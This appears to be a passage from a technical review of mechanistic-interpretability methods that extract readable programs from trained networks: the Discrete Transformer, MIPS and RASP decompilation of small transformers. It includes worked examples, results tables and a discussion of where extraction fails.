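Friedman and colleagues restricted every choice from the start. Researchers can instead restrict the network less, let gradient descent find whatever solution it can, and look for the program afterwards. The Discrete Transformer still forces the flow of information to become discrete during training. MIPS trains an ordinary recurrent network, but uses the smallest one that works. The least restrictive method converts standard transformers into RASP programs.

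### Discrete wiring with ordinary arithmetic

*Weights to Code* (Zhang et al., January 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer. Like a Transformer Program, it keeps separate variables at each position, but each variable is a single number, which can be fractional, instead of a category.

Annealing makes two kinds of choice discrete: which variables each part reads, and which position each attention head copies from. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1, while sampling shifts from Gumbel-Softmax to a variant that can give options a weight of exactly zero. The arithmetic remains continuous. Small feed-forward networks each read two numbers and output one, and a final layer sums the variables with trainable weights.

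After training, software recovers each component separately. For each attention head, it uses recorded attention patterns to test whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. Some heads fitted neither hypothesis, but they didn't affect the answers. For each small feed-forward network, the software uses symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the recorded outputs from the inputs. It then works backwards from the final answer, replacing each variable with its formula until only the original inputs are left.

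In one task, the network had to output 1 if the current bit x differed from the previous bit p, and 0 otherwise. Slightly shortened, the extracted code was:

```
v      = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * v + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * p
```

Few readers would recognise the task from this expression. Apart from rounding, it multiplies out to x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

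Training was much more reliable than in most of the earlier systems. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the network on three tasks. Every network they tried that had one or two layers, with at least two heads and two small feed-forward networks in each layer, gave a working program from all three random initialisations. But the tasks were easy, with sequences of ten items and rules that needed only two or three nearby values. Larger networks also produced longer code. The program from a four-layer network that added the last two numbers was 78 lines long, and a penalty on the final layer's weights reduced it to 22.

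The extracted program also depends on what the network is allowed to read. In a task about a spring, with inputs x and answers y, the network usually learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When the researchers hid the two most recent answers, the network learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Applying the first rule to yₜ₋₁ shows that the two rules are equivalent. An extracted program therefore describes how one network solves a task, and another network may solve it differently.

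### MIPS and the smallest network that works

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, imposed no discrete choices during training. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), uses recurrent networks of the form

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)  yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where h is the hidden state, and f and g are small feed-forward networks. For each task, they trained networks of different sizes, with five random initialisations each, and searched for the smallest that answered every test example correctly.

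The weights of such a network usually look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, doubling a hidden value doesn't change the output if the next weight halves it. MIPS therefore chooses coordinates that make the weights simpler, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this simplification, a program for adding the last five numbers started from values such as 198, −11 and 483, whereas with it, five variables held the last five numbers.

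MIPS then looks for discrete values in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the hidden states instead form four clusters, they may represent two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Giles and colleagues also grouped hidden states into clusters, but MIPS then replaces the table of transitions with formulas.

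For binary addition, the resulting program amounts to:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of bits c, d, lowest first:
    output carry xor c xor d
    carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

Here "xor" gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The program uses the standard method of adding column by column with a carry. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds numbers of any length, although the proof took manual work.

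MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given a pair of ten-number lists as an example and three attempts. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't indicate how MIPS would compare with current language models.

The researchers had already discarded tasks on which training failed to reach 100% accuracy, so in each of the 30 failures a network had learned to answer the test examples but MIPS could not extract a correct program. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. In some tasks, a few entries in the recovered table were wrong, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number, the network stored information in continuous values that did not form separate clusters.

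Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of MIPS on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and added five tasks with fractional ones:

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number tasks with perfect accuracy | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Binary addition | 100% | 99% |
| Balanced brackets | not solved | 98% |
| Binary division by 3 | not solved | 67% |
| Motion in a magnetic field | not solved | 2% |
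| Five tasks with fractional values | not applicable | small errors |

MIPS and the Discrete Transformer did about equally well on the shared tasks, but the Discrete Transformer had an advantage on tasks that require memory. It could read earlier answers, so it could compute a running total by adding the latest number to the previous answer. The recurrent networks in MIPS had to keep the total in their hidden state.

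### From ordinary weights to a short RASP program

In February 2026, the NeuroExplicit researchers described a method for transformers with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 but only one to four layers. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

The first step rewrites the transformer as a program in a variant of RASP. At the start, the vector at position i is Etᵢ + Ppᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ are one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and E and P are trained tables. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K gives positions i and j the score

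(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ. The matrix in the middle has one row and one column for each token, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another. The other terms give similar tables for positions, or for tokens and positions together. Repeating this for every route through the network gives a program with the same output.

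The rewriting is exact only if a fixed rescaling can replace layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to how spread out its entries are. This replacement works for some trained networks but not others. The rewritten program can also be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines.

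The second step removes everything that has little effect on the output. Each connection gets a trainable gate, and gradient descent minimises

difference from the original predictions + λ × expected number of connections kept

where λ sets how strongly to favour short programs. During this training, a gate can mix the real signal with a constant, so the method uses a relaxation much like those in differentiable interpreters. But it only has to decide what to delete from a network that already works. The software prunes in stages, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

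Both networks for finding the most frequent symbol were reduced to three lines of code. The first line calculates how often each symbol occurs, the second uses each frequency as that symbol's score, and the third turns the scores into a prediction.

In the last step, the software tries to replace the remaining tables and feed-forward networks with named primitives, such as "key equals query". It succeeded for 34% of the operations that select positions, 30% of those that produce output scores and 19% of the feed-forward operations. A person has to interpret the rest from plots.

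The researchers measured faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original network make the same prediction at every position that counts. They chose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. After all the steps, match accuracy averaged 95%.

### The copying program line by line

One network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. In words, the extracted program is:

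```
1  s1 = select the position just before this one
2  a1 = the token at that position
3  s2 = select the position whose a1 equals the current token
4  a2 = the token at that position
5  give a2 a high score
6  give the end marker a small fixed score
7  output the token with the highest score
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, and the network has just finished writing its copy after the separator:

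| Position | Token | a1 (previous token) | Position selected by line 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | | |
| 2 | 14 | start marker | | |
| 3 | 23 | 14 | | |
| 4 | 6 | 23 | | |
| 5 | separator | 6 | 2, by a special rule | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | separator | 3 | 23 |
| 7 | 23 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 23 | 5 | end marker |

Lines 1 and 2 label each position with the token before it. At position 6 the current token is 14, so line 3 looks for a position labelled 14 and finds position 3. Position 7 is also labelled 14, but it comes later, so position 6 can't read it. Line 4 retrieves the 23 stored at position 3, and line 5 passes it to the output. At position 8 the program retrieves the separator instead of a number, and line 6 then makes it output the end marker.

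The method works because each number appears only once in the list. If 14 appeared twice, followed once by 23 and once by 6, line 3 would select both places and line 4 would blend the two answers.

An ordinary transformer learned the same two steps that Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Program used to match letters and numbers. An automatic procedure extracted the program from this network, whereas Graves and colleagues wrote their copying pseudocode by hand. People can run the extracted program and compare it with the network, which it matched on 94% of test inputs.

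A network can also change its method during training with little change in accuracy. The researchers decompiled one network at two points in its training on lists in which numbers could repeat but no pair of neighbouring numbers could. The earlier version matched the last two tokens separately and added the results. The later version was a more complicated program that combined three tokens into one large variable.

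### When no short program was found

The NeuroExplicit researchers trained ten networks from different random initialisations on each of eight tasks:

| Task | Correct on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Reversing, no repeated numbers | 8 | 9 |
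| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

Here "correct on longer inputs" means more than 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Ordinary training also has restart problems, since only one counting network in ten generalised, about the same as the restart success rate of the Neural Random-Access Machine on its hardest tasks.

No setting produced length generalisation on three other tasks: copying strings with many repeats, deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and binary addition. Decompilation failed on all three. The best addition network got only half the answers right even at the lengths it was trained on.

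Some networks gave the right answers but still could not be decompiled. The researchers examined six that were almost perfect at training lengths but did badly on longer inputs. When the program only had to match the network at training lengths, decompilation succeeded for three and failed for three.

They also trained transformers on 17 formal languages. Fourteen networks generalised to longer inputs, and the method decompiled nine of these. It succeeded with brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 levels deep but failed with 3 levels, because a fixed rescaling could not replace layer normalisation in that network. A short program for 3 levels almost certainly exists, since a program for another depth would work with its limit changed to 3. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a task has no short program, or even that the network hasn't learned one.

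### Constraint during training or extraction afterwards

These results weaken the case for using a differentiable interpreter to learn simple procedures. If ordinary training produces a transformer that copies a list, and software can reduce that transformer to a seven-line program, then learning the procedure doesn't require trainable program text.

But ordinary networks also have built-in structure. The parts of a transformer correspond to RASP's operations, which helps keep the programs short. The transformers failed at binary addition and at telling odd from even, but MIPS extracted correct programs for both tasks from small recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step. Choosing a suitable type of network may therefore serve some of the same purpose as choosing primitives did in earlier systems.

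The extraction methods also used far more data. Gaunt and colleagues gave TerpreT 5 to 16 examples per task, whereas the transformers could train on nearly two million. None of the three extraction studies tested a differentiable interpreter on its tasks or included the linked lists that were so difficult for the earlier systems.

A constrained network always yields a program that exactly matches its discretised form, though the program may be long or wrong. Extraction after training may find no program, or one that matches the network only most of the time.

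The successes so far also come from small networks trained on one task each. The NeuroExplicit researchers doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. Parts of one might be, since other researchers have found attention heads in language models that work like the copying program. Only extraction can be applied to a network already in use, because constraint requires training a new one. For a new system that people must be able to read, constraint is safer if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.
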